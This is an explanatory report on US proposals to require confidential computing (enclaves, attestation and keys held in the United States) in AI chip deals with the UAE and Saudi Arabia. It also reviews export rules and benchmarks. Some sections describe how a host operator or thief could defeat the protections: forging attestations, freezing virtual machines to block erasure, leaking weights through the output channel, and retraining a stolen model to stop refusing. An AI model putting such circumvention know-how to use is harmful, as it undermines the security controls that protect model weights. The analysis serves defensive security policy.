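# Proposals to require confidential computing in Gulf and other foreign AI compute deals

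## What are the foreign AI compute deals, and what is the worry about model weights?

Confidential computing processes data inside hardware that keeps it encrypted or isolated from whoever runs the machine. Some American policy analysts want the US government to require it in deals that send very large numbers of advanced AI chips abroad, above all to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. An American company could then run its AI models in a Gulf data center without the host company or state being able, at least in principle, to copy them. Most of the deals behind these proposals date from a single week in May 2025, and only a small part of what was announced then has been finished so far.

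### The deals of May 2025

President Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE that month. On 15 May he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. The industry measures data centers by the power they can draw, because chips change from year to year. One gigawatt is roughly the electricity use of 700,000 homes, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site, which the Emirati AI company G42 would build and then operate with several American companies. Only US "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud services, and approved cloud providers would be allowed to use the computing. The UAE promised strict measures to prevent diversion of the technology, and the two governments said they would work together to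 check who the customers are.

G42, which hosts the machines in the UAE, is close to the state. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American investment firm Silver Lake all hold stakes in it. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the UAE's national security adviser, which also puts him near the top of the country's security services.

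The best-known number in the deal came from anonymous officials and was provisional. According to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027. A fifth of them, 100,000 a year, would go to G42 and the rest to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. The negotiators left the security requirements to a working group that did not yet exist. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025), in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*, put G42's share over the life of the deal at the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s, around four times what the Biden administration's rules would have allowed it. (The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit.)

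The campus gained its first tenant a week after the unveiling, when OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a 1-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi with G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners. The first 200 megawatts are due in 2026. OpenAI presented the project as the first of ten such national partnerships it hoped to strike in an initial phase, so other countries' deals may well include whatever terms Washington settles on for Abu Dhabi.

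The main party in Saudi Arabia is Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. NVIDIA (2025) announced that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of data centers over five years and fill them with several hundred thousand GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The first order was for 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. By November 2025, Humain was talking about up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years, across Saudi Arabia and the United States.

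Supporters of the deals argued that they would bring Gulf money and energy into American AI and pull two undecided states away from Chinese suppliers. Critics replied that the US was moving critical infrastructure to authoritarian countries whose interests only partly match its own. Nobody outside the talks had seen the terms. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*, written soon after the tour, lists what was still unknown: what physical and cyber security conditions the US would attach to the chips, who could access the data centers remotely, and what the penalties for a breach would be.

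### What exists in December 2026

Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts were complete, and that the developer, a G42 company called Khazna, was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site is now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems before regular use. Buildings can be finished before any chips are running in them, and *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers through satellite images and company statements, still listed the site's working capacity as zero on 18 November.

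Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will have as much computing power as about 253,000 H100s. Elon Musk's Colossus in Tennessee, the world's largest AI cluster in May 2025, had about 200,000 high-end chips. The full gigawatt would hold about 2 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's median guess for its completion is January 2028, though its latest satellite image of the site is a year old. Epoch AI also judges that G42 probably owns the chips and that OpenAI will use them. If so, an American developer's models will run on machines owned by a company under the Emirati national security adviser.

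The other 4 gigawatts are less certain. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was rethinking its plan after Iran's strikes on Gulf data centers, with the later phases now likely to go to several sites around the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

Chip deliveries have lagged behind data center construction. The US government approved sales equivalent to 35,000 GB300s each to G42 and Humain only in November 2025, and by July 2026, when a new US rule opened the UAE to far larger shipments, G42 had received no more than a "first batch" of undisclosed size, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

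Humain is using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, to serve customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*. Humain and a partner, DataVolt, have also started work on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, as MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September. A smaller plan may matter more for model security. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* reports an expansion of about 27,000 GPUs, with 50 megawatts of the capacity going to an unnamed American customer in 2027, subject to final agreements. If that customer develops AI models, its models too would sit on machines in someone else's building.

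### Weights, training, inference and licenses

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights. During training, a very large group of chips runs text and other data through the model, and a program gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. For a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, this takes enormous computing power on top of years of research. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a portable drive.

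Inference is the use of a finished model. The operator loads the model's weights into the memory of a set of chips, which combine them with a user's request to compute an answer. The user never sees the weights, but the machine has to hold all of them. A developer that wants to serve customers in the Gulf from a Gulf data center must therefore send its weights there, even if it trains nothing in the region. Encrypting the weights in transit and on disk is routine, but on an ordinary server they are in readable form while the chips work on them, and whoever administers the server can generally read its memory.

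An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licenses for AI chips and can attach conditions, such as security measures, reporting requirements, or limits on who may use the chips. The US began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to countries including the UAE, because officials feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries. The Gulf deals therefore needed US approval, and analysts who want a technical safeguard in Gulf data centers usually look first to the license conditions.

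### Three different risks

Most of the debate over the deals has been about China gaining access to American chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes this focus on chip diversion and remote access by Chinese users, and lists diversion alongside intellectual property theft and model misuse as dangers. A measure that addresses one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

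Diversion is the physical loss of chips, which happens when someone resells them or moves them out of the data center and on to China. Inspectors can count chips, and location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, can detect when one moves. The damage is roughly proportional to the number of chips lost, and it is hard to remove many unnoticed from a large campus full of heavy racks.

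Remote access lets the wrong people use the chips without moving them. A Chinese company could rent time on a cluster in Abu Dhabi, perhaps through a front company, and train its own model there. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that computing power can be diverted in this way even if the hardware remains secure. The defense is to know who the customers are and what they run. Confidential computing does little to help with this and could even hinder it, since hardware that hides a customer's work from the operator also makes it harder for the operator to notice a forbidden training run. A customer can also misuse a model just by sending it requests, without any access to the weights.

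Weight theft means copying a model from a machine that its developer does not control, which can happen without moving any chips. Washington can stop future chip shipments, but it cannot recall a copied file. The thief can also run the copy without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The harm is limited because the thief still needs chips to run the model. But inference for a modest number of users takes far less computing than training, so a state that could not have trained the model might well be able to use it.

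Confidential computing mainly addresses this last risk, the theft of weights, which arises only where someone puts valuable weights on foreign machines. A G42 cluster that ran only Emirati models would have no American weights to steal, though it would still raise the questions of diversion and remote access.

### Who might take the weights, and what they can reach

The host state has the most ways to get at the weights. It can order the operator to cooperate, send officers into the building, or take the machines away and study them in a laboratory for months. CSIS cites reporting on years of covert hacking and surveillance by the Emirati government and DarkMatter, a firm under its control. G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a scandal in 2019. This history shows capability and some willingness, but not that the UAE would steal from its most important technology supplier.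 The risk of being caught, and possibly losing future chips, is a serious deterrent for now, but Just Security's 2025 analysis raises the possibility that Gulf states might one day find AI so strategically important that they try to seize the chips outright.

A rogue employee has less time and no legal power, and what they can get depends on their job. An administrator with the right passwords could read an ordinary server's memory and send the weights out over the network without entering the building. A technician who replaces failed parts might pull a drive or attach a small device, but would have to do it within minutes and under cameras. Either could work for the host operator, a contractor, or the American tenant.

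Another possible attacker is the intelligence service of a third country, usually China. It starts without access, so it would have to break in over the network, recruit an insider or tamper with equipment before delivery. Its powers would then depend on how it got in. A stolen administrator's account, for example, would give it an administrator's powers. The UAE's ties to China make some of these routes more plausible. G42 says it has sold its Chinese investments, and one of its representatives told the CSIS visitors that it had scrapped $1.7 to $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware. But the investments reportedly went to another Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees. The state telecommunications company e& also signed a new agreement with the Chinese manufacturer Huawei in February 2024 on infrastructure that includes data centers.

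Insiders and foreign spies threaten data centers in Virginia too. When the CSIS group toured a G42 data center in late 2024, G42 and Microsoft representatives said its security matched normal American commercial standards. The visitors found no evidence against this, but asked whether those standards would stop state attackers in the United States or the UAE. Gulf data centers carry a further risk because the government with lawful control of the building is not the developer's own.

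### The proposed condition

Confidential computing is meant to let a developer use a foreign data center without trusting the people in it. Its advocates would attach a three-part condition to the deals. First, the model weights would be readable only inside enclaves, protected areas of a processor or GPU that the operator's software cannot read. Second, each enclave would have to supply an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying itself and the software it has loaded, and someone outside the host's control would check it. Third, the decryption keys would be kept in the United States, and their holder would send one to an enclave abroad only after its attestation had passed. Until then, the data center would have only an encrypted file. If the holder stopped sending keys, a machine that restarted could not load the model again.

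## How would an enclave with keys held in the United States work in a foreign data center?

Suppose an American developer wants to serve a one-terabyte model from a server in Abu Dhabi. The server has an Intel processor and eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. An Emirati company owns the server and employs everyone with physical access to it.

Companies already sell most of the parts that the proposed condition would need. NVIDIA publishes a blueprint for running frontier models on a customer's machines while the developer keeps control of the weights. Google offers its Gemini models on customers' premises with NVIDIA's confidential computing, according to IT-Online, and NVIDIA has announced that the same technology will help Apple extend its Private Cloud Compute service to Google's cloud. The untrusted host in these arrangements is a business customer or a cloud company, whereas in Abu Dhabi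 it would be a company close to the state, which would be a much more capable opponent if it turned hostile.

### Preparing the model in the United States

The developer needs an encrypted model and a program that can decrypt and run it inside the enclave. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper from the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats this program as public. The host can read all of it, so it must not contain any passwords or keys. To make sure nobody can change the program unnoticed, the developer computes a hash of the finished version, which is a fingerprint that comes out differently if even one character changes, and records it as the expected value.

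A matching fingerprint shows only that the program is the one the developer approved. If the program had a mistake that made it write the weights to a log file, the fingerprint would still match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to audit the source code. They also suggest that the parties build the program separately and compare the results, because an attacker who controls the build machine could add code that is not in the source. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disables remote login and leaves out the root shell, a command line that gives an administrator full control of the system.

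A data key encrypts the model weights, and a master key, which never leaves the key service in the United States, encrypts the data key. The developer can then send the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key abroad together. At this stage, the host operator cannot read the weights. But the unencrypted original is still in the United States and could be stolen there.

### From encrypted file to running model

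The file travels over an ordinary network connection into the operator's storage. The operator learns its size and arrival time and can copy it freely, but the copies are useless without the data key, so at this point the developer is trusting only the encryption.

The operator's staff then start a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software on a larger one. In the confidential kind, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's software never receives. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The operator still sets up the host's firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware), chooses which GPUs the virtual machine gets, and switches on their protected mode. It could load a doctored program or leave the protection off, but the machine would then fail the checks that follow, and the operator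 would still have only an encrypted file.

A verifier in the United States now sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The machine has to include the nonce in its reply, so the operator can't replay a recording of an earlier, legitimate start. The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint of the program in the virtual machine. Each GPU records the firmware it loads as it boots, opens an encrypted session with the virtual machine, and signs its own report with a private key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory and that no software or firmware can read, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. The operator carries these messages over its network and can block them, but any change to a report invalidates its signature. The developer has to trust Intel and Nvidia to have designed the chips properly and kept the signing keys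 secret, because anyone who extracted an attestation key could forge a report from a machine with no protection.

The verifier compares the reports with reference values, a list of the approved program, firmware versions and settings. Nvidia runs an online service that checks GPU reports, and Intel's service passes GPU evidence on to it. Intel advises checking the processor and the GPU together because the processor's enclave manages the data that goes to the GPU. For developers that do not want to depend on a chip maker's online service, Nvidia also documents a local verifier and attestation that customers manage themselves. Whoever does the checking, the result depends on the list being accurate. If the list still includes a firmware version with a known security hole, a vulnerable machine will pass.

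If the reports pass, the key service releases the data key. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* says this should happen only if the workload is the approved image on approved hardware. In the design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave has already generated a temporary key pair and put the public key in its signed report. The key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with that public key, and sends it to Abu Dhabi. The message travels over the operator's network, but only the enclave has the private key needed to decrypt it.

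The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights in its protected memory. It encrypts them again before sending them to the GPUs, which decrypt them and keep them in their own memory, which the host can't access. This encryption slows the transfer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes a second into each GPU. If all eight GPUs loaded at once and the disks kept up, a terabyte would take about 13 seconds. In another test, they measured only 3.5 gigabytes a second, against 51.6 without protection, so the same load would take 36 seconds instead of two or three. Either delay is trivial for a model that then runs for days.

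The operator can still watch the server's power draw and the volume of traffic between its parts. It can also see the data that organizes the queue of commands going to the GPU. Gu, Valdez, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that Nvidia's system encrypts the content of the commands but not this data. The queue data does not reveal the weights, but it gives an attacker some information about what the machine is doing.

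Once the model is running, the program should communicate only through a narrow, predefined channel that carries customers' requests in and answers out. The AI developer Cohere encrypts this traffic all the way into the virtual machines, so the load balancer (which spreads requests over servers) and the network handle only ciphertext. The operator of such a system would still see when requests arrive and roughly how long they are.

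A narrow tunnel would slow a leak of the model's weights. The highest output that Asad and Grunseid measured on a protected eight-GPU server was about 5,700 tokens, or word fragments, a second. At roughly four bytes per token, a flaw that leaked the weights through the text channel would take about 17 months to leak a terabyte. A hundred servers leaking different parts would take only about five days, so the developer would also have to watch the traffic. The developer would be relying on its own code to avoid such a flaw, because the hardware offers little protection against it. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* lists application flaws among the risks that the protection does not cover.

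### Who controls the keys, and who can inspect the chips

With this in place, the developer no longer has to trust the operator's administrators to keep the model secret, but it does have to trust whoever runs the key service. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* assigns the reference values and the records of key releases to a "key-release authority". In a Gulf deployment, the authority could be the developer, an American cloud company or a government agency, and any of them could release the key to the wrong machine by mistake or under pressure.

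The key service would also have to be in the United States. In one version of NVIDIA's deployment flow, the model's owner puts the keys in an on-premises key service. If that service were in Abu Dhabi, the United States could not withhold the keys. Buying a standard confidential-computing product would therefore not be enough to meet the proposed condition.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare several places to run the key service. The most convenient is the cloud company's own key service, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account there could edit the policy to give himself access. If the developer runs the service on its own machine, that risk goes away, but it has to build a secure key store and write code to check attestations, which is easy to get wrong. The developer could also run the key service inside the same enclave as the model, so the key never leaves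 the protected hardware.

RAND, an American research organization, defines five security levels for model weights. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the top two, SL4 and SL5, effectively require the key to stay inside the enclave. Taken literally, this would put the key in Abu Dhabi, while the Gulf proposals aim to keep it under American control. A separate enclave in the United States might satisfy both aims, but it would have to send a usable key abroad each time a server started, and it is doubtful that this meets RAND's standard.

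For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. An intruder would then have few chances to request a key. But a server that crashed in Abu Dhabi might have to wait until someone in the United States was available to reconnect the key service.

The chip makers are harder to check than the key service. Gu and colleagues describe Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. A developer can audit its own loader, but it mostly has to trust Nvidia about what happens inside the GPU. That is less of an added risk for American developers than for a foreign government, because they already run everything they have on these chips.

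### Protection across many GPUs

A B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least six. With eight, about 460 gigabytes remain for work in progress. The weights are split across the GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them, so the protection has to cover those links as well.

Some policy papers still treat confidential computing across multiple GPUs as impossible. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) said that GPU confidential computing did not yet support workloads on more than one GPU. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) repeated the statement, citing that paper, and concluded that enclaves were better suited to single-GPU checks than to full frontier training runs.

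By then the statement was wrong. On Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, NVIDIA supports a mode that places eight GPUs and the four switches between them inside one confidential virtual machine. But this mode leaves traffic between the GPUs unencrypted, which is a serious gap. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose this data, but adds that equipment for reading the proprietary link may be hard to obtain. That difficulty offers little protection if the attacker might be a state. Eight H100s, the standard Hopper chip, also have only 640 gigabytes of memory in total, too little for a terabyte model.

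Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware. NVIDIA supports this for up to eight GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid ran large models on eight B200s with encrypted links. With the newer Rubin generation, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* extends the protection to a whole rack, the 72-GPU Vera Rubin NVL72.

Ansari's caution about frontier training is still partly justified, though for a different reason. On the Blackwell system that Asad and Grunseid tested, turning on the protection blocks direct transfers between GPUs in different servers. The data has to go through the processors at both ends, over a slower encrypted path. A model that fits on one server avoids this, but a training run on thousands of GPUs cannot. Some large inference services also split each request between servers, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much the indirect path would slow them.

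It is also unclear whether the chips the Gulf is buying can run this design. Nvidia's list of protected Blackwell systems names the HGX B200 and HGX B300, and the published tests used machines of this kind with Intel processors. Humain's first order was for GB300s, which combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own Grace processor, so those tests do not show that the design works on them. Anyone writing a license condition would need to confirm that each chip model supports the protection before requiring it.

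### How much speed it costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same server with the protection on and off. NVIDIA ran a similar test on its B300. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two small models on a single GPU, the older H100, in Google's cloud. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested one H100 as it switched between three small models, loading each as requests for it came in.

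The table gives the share of normal output that each system lost. The two H100 papers report how much faster the unprotected machine was, so their percentages are higher than the table's (17.7% and 21.1% for Wang and colleagues, 45 to 70% for Martínez Ibarra and colleagues).

| Test | Hardware | Work | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | 229-billion-weight model, long answers | 1.5% |
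| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | same model, long answers | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | same model, short answers | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | 8-billion-weight model, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300 | 397-billion-weight model | 1–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | models of 7 and 30 billion weights | 15–17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | 1 H100 | switching between three small models | 31–41% |

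The protection hardly slows the GPUs' calculations. Asad and Grunseid traced the losses to communication. Each time the processor gives the GPU a piece of work, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, the software sent about 185 pieces of work for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. In a synthetic test, it cut the slowdown from 141% to 4%. The very high losses on a single B200 had a related cause. The software had to wait for each encrypted copy back from the GPU. After Asad and Grunseid patched the software, the loss on a single GPU was below 1%, though they measured this with a different model.

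Encrypting NVLink traffic reduces the links' speed by 10 to 18%, and software cannot restore it. This slows the model most while it reads a request, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data, and much less while it writes the answer. The proportional slowdown is therefore greater for short answers than for long ones. During training, the GPUs exchange a lot of data throughout, and the protection made each step take 11 to 13% longer in the better configurations.

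The H100 results look worse partly because of what the researchers tested. Martínez Ibarra and colleagues attribute most of their performance loss to loading models through the encrypted link, which a Gulf server that keeps one model in memory would rarely do. Wang and colleagues kept a single model loaded and still found a clear loss, and the first word of an answer took 22 to 28% longer to arrive. With protection on, their larger model reached its maximum output at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with about 40 without it. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity for similar single-H100 systems. Their setup was not fully secured, because they ran the tests with Secure Boot, a check on the software that starts the machine, switched off.

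For a well-configured Blackwell server, a performance loss in the low single digits of percent seems a fair estimate, though the loss is larger for short answers. The two Blackwell tests agree fairly well, but both come from companies that profit from confidential computing. Neither test covered a terabyte model, and the largest model tested had 397 billion one-byte weights, less than half that size.

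On Epoch AI's estimate for the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, a 3% loss would be equivalent to losing 7,600 H100s. A 35% loss, the figure for unmodified software on one GPU, would be equivalent to losing nearly 89,000. How much computing power the condition takes away could therefore depend on how well the tenant's engineers configure the software.

### What happens if the keys stop coming

The key holder has the most power when a machine starts. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, and the weights stay in the GPUs' memory once loaded. If the American key service stopped responding, every server in Abu Dhabi that had already loaded the model could keep running it. The operator could not add servers, load a new version of the model, or bring a server back after a crash or a power cut. Computing capacity would shrink as machines failed, but a well-run data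 center could keep some of them running for a long time.

The weights would still be inside the enclave, and the program could refuse requests from anyone the developer had not approved, so the operator could not use those machines however it liked. But an operator that had broken with Washington would have unsupervised time with servers that hold the decrypted model. Withholding keys also would not undo an earlier leak. Anyone who had obtained the data key, for instance with a forged attestation, could still decrypt the stored file at any time.

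A developer could tighten its control by making the permission expire. NVFlare, Nvidia's software for organizations that train a model together without pooling their data, already repeats its checks while it runs. NVFlare's *Confidential Computing* describes how the sites generate new attestation tokens at regular intervals and validate each other's. The program in Abu Dhabi could similarly request a new permission every few hours and erase the weights if it received none. Customers would have less reliable access, because a cut undersea cable or a fault at the key service could take the model offline across the Gulf.

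Even then the operator could get around the erasure. It controls when the virtual machine gets time on the processor, and it would keep that control under the protection Nvidia describes. If it froze the virtual machine before the permission ran out, the program could not erase anything. Nobody could use the model while the machine was frozen, but the weights would stay in the GPUs' memory as long as the power was on.

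## What has the US government required so far?

The US government has never publicly required confidential computing in foreign AI compute deals. None of its published export rules and approvals for Gulf AI chips requires enclaves, attestation or American-held keys. BIS came closest in January 2025, with security requirements for model weights that would have been hard to meet on an ordinary server, but it abandoned them before they took effect. It has since approved chips for the Gulf on terms it has not published. In July 2026 it also stopped requiring licenses for G42, OpenAI and other companies involved in the Abu Dhabi campus, which removed the most obvious place to put a confidential-computing condition.

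### Approving data centers one at a time

An American supplier normally applies for a license for each sale. In October 2024, BIS created an alternative for foreign data centers, the Data Center Validated End User program. A company could apply once to have a data center approved, and suppliers could then ship chips there without applying for a license each time.

In return, the rule in the Federal Register (2024) required a company to list its current and potential customers, describe its physical security and its employees' access to the machines, submit a cybersecurity plan, and explain how much computing each use would need. The host government had to give the US government assurances about the safe use of the technology. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviewed the application, and if it agreed, BIS sent the company a letter with conditions. These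 could include inspections by US officials or limits on computing for certain countries. Twice a year, the data center had to report its chip inventory, its customers and what they were using the chips for.

These requirements help against diversion and remote access. But applicants did not have to describe model weights, and a data center could have met every item on the list even if its administrators could read every server's memory. BIS tailored the conditions to each case, so it could have added an enclave requirement to a particular company's letter, but the examples of conditions in the published rule do not include one.

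### The weight-security duties of January 2025

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Besides limits on chips abroad, the rule added an export control on model weights. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025), the control covered certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. A developer would have needed a license or an exemption to send a covered model's weights abroad.

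BIS also rewrote the validated end-user program and attached an annex of 19 conditions. The annex let approved companies store covered weights in a list of closely allied countries, which did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia. It barred them from storing the weights in China or other states under a US arms embargo. Everywhere else, the facility had to be "owned or operated" by a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an allied country. A data center that G42 both owned and ran therefore could not have held the weights of a covered American model. But an American company could apparently have operated one in a building owned by G42, so the rule did not keep covered weights off Emirati-owned hardware altogether.

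A facility outside the allied countries also had to meet a long list of security standards. Some were the usual ones for sensitive US government data, with an outside auditor checking compliance every year. The server areas could not have windows, and the facility needed either a roving guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The company needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and software and hardware that could detect and defeat tampering.

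For the weights themselves, the annex had three further requirements:

- The company had to store them on dedicated devices that no other organization used.
- It had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, work out how much data the interface legitimately needed to send, and cap the rate at that level.
- Any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months "must provide access only through a narrow, well-defined API". (An API is a fixed set of requests that a program will answer.)

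For a one-terabyte model, the six-month limit is about 63 kilobytes a second. The eight-GPU server that Asad and Grunseid tested produces text at around 23 kilobytes a second, so an interface serving three such servers would have exceeded the limit. Developers could have accepted that, because a service that takes questions and returns text is a narrow API anyway.

Taken literally, the annex ruled out ordinary administrator access to any machine running a covered model. Someone with full control of an ordinary server can copy its memory at well over a thousand times the limit, and a root shell is not a narrow API. Using an enclave would have been one way to comply. A company could also have tried to restrict all traffic leaving the part of the data center that held the weights, but that would have done less to stop an administrator who could walk in and attach a drive.

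BIS did not choose between these methods. The annex does not mention confidential computing, enclaves or keys held in the United States, and it uses the word "attested" only for the auditor's yearly certificate. Unlike a chip's signed report, a yearly audit can cover guards and staff vetting, but it does not check the software on each server before the weights arrive. BIS also made every best practice in a National Security Agency guidance sheet, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, binding on approved companies, so their duties went beyond the text of the annex.

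The annex was mostly about China. Its staff rules excluded people who had worked for the governments, militaries or intelligence services of China and other embargoed countries, and its ownership rules screened for influence from the same countries. Ten years in Emirati intelligence would not by itself have made an engineer fail either test. The company did need a general program against insider threats, but the duty to prevent seizure of chips most clearly concerns the host state. A private company has few ways to stop a government that sends police to take the chips.

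### Abandoned two days before the deadline

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the Diffusion Rule, and until January 2026 to comply with its main security paragraphs. On 13 May, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that officials would not enforce the rule and that a replacement would follow. BIS objected to the rule's "burdensome new regulatory requirements" and to the offense it had caused in dozens of countries. BIS did not comment on the requirements for securing model weights. On 15 May, the US and UAE presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

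The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, though. GAO, Congress's auditor, found a year later in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect, while Commerce acted as if it had already repealed it. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. The rule's legal status made little practical difference to the security of weights, because BIS never enforced the annex and nobody learned whether a Gulf data center could have met its requirements.

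### The approvals of November 2025

The first large approvals for the Gulf companies G42 and Humain came six months later. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorized each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that both met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department added that BIS "is engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still open at the time.

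The public knows little more than that. In its January 2026 memo *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia*, the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank that favors the Gulf partnerships, called the existing language a "vague mandate" and urged the government to publish the requirements.

The licenses could have carried a confidential-computing condition. BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* requires the exporter to tell the other parties in writing about any conditions that apply to them and, if the license requires it, to get their written acknowledgment. BIS could have required G42 to run American models only in enclaves, with the keys in the United States, and to acknowledge that condition in writing. It could also have enforced the condition by revoking the license, which it can do without notice.

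A limit on the number of chips restricts how much computing a host could divert, but it can't replace such a condition, because stealing a model's weights takes only one server that holds them. One eight-GPU machine running a frontier model in Abu Dhabi creates nearly the same risk that someone will copy the weights as a thousand such machines.

In a January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales to China, BIS required the buyer to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. The government has not published comparable detail about its security conditions for G42 and Humain.

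### A replacement rule that never arrived

BIS sent a successor to the Diffusion Rule for White House review in February 2026. The official agenda entry, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), described it as a "more streamlined framework for enabling the secure deployment" of American AI technology abroad. But Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the draft would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world.

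Freifeld (2026), reporting for Reuters, saw a document describing a possible rule under which exports of 200,000 chips or more would require foreign investment in American data centers or "security guarantees". The guarantees could have meant anything from better physical security to enclaves. If investment was an alternative, a rich state might have been able to avoid giving guarantees by investing. The approvals for G42 and Humain, at 35,000 chips each, were far below the threshold.

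Commerce withdrew the rule on 13 March without giving a reason. A former official told Freifeld that the administration was probably divided over how to combine global dominance in AI with national security. In a later version of Freifeld's story, a current official said the text had only ever been a draft.

Three days after the withdrawal, another part of the Commerce Department, the International Trade Administration, launched the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and other AI technology to foreign buyers. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the program as separate from the BIS rule. The program does not determine who needs a license, so BIS still had to decide that for the Gulf.

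### License-free chips for the UAE

In a final rule dated 10 July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, BIS kept the general license requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE but exempted a list of Approved Entities. To qualify, the final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list, but a separate purchaser or intermediary need not be.

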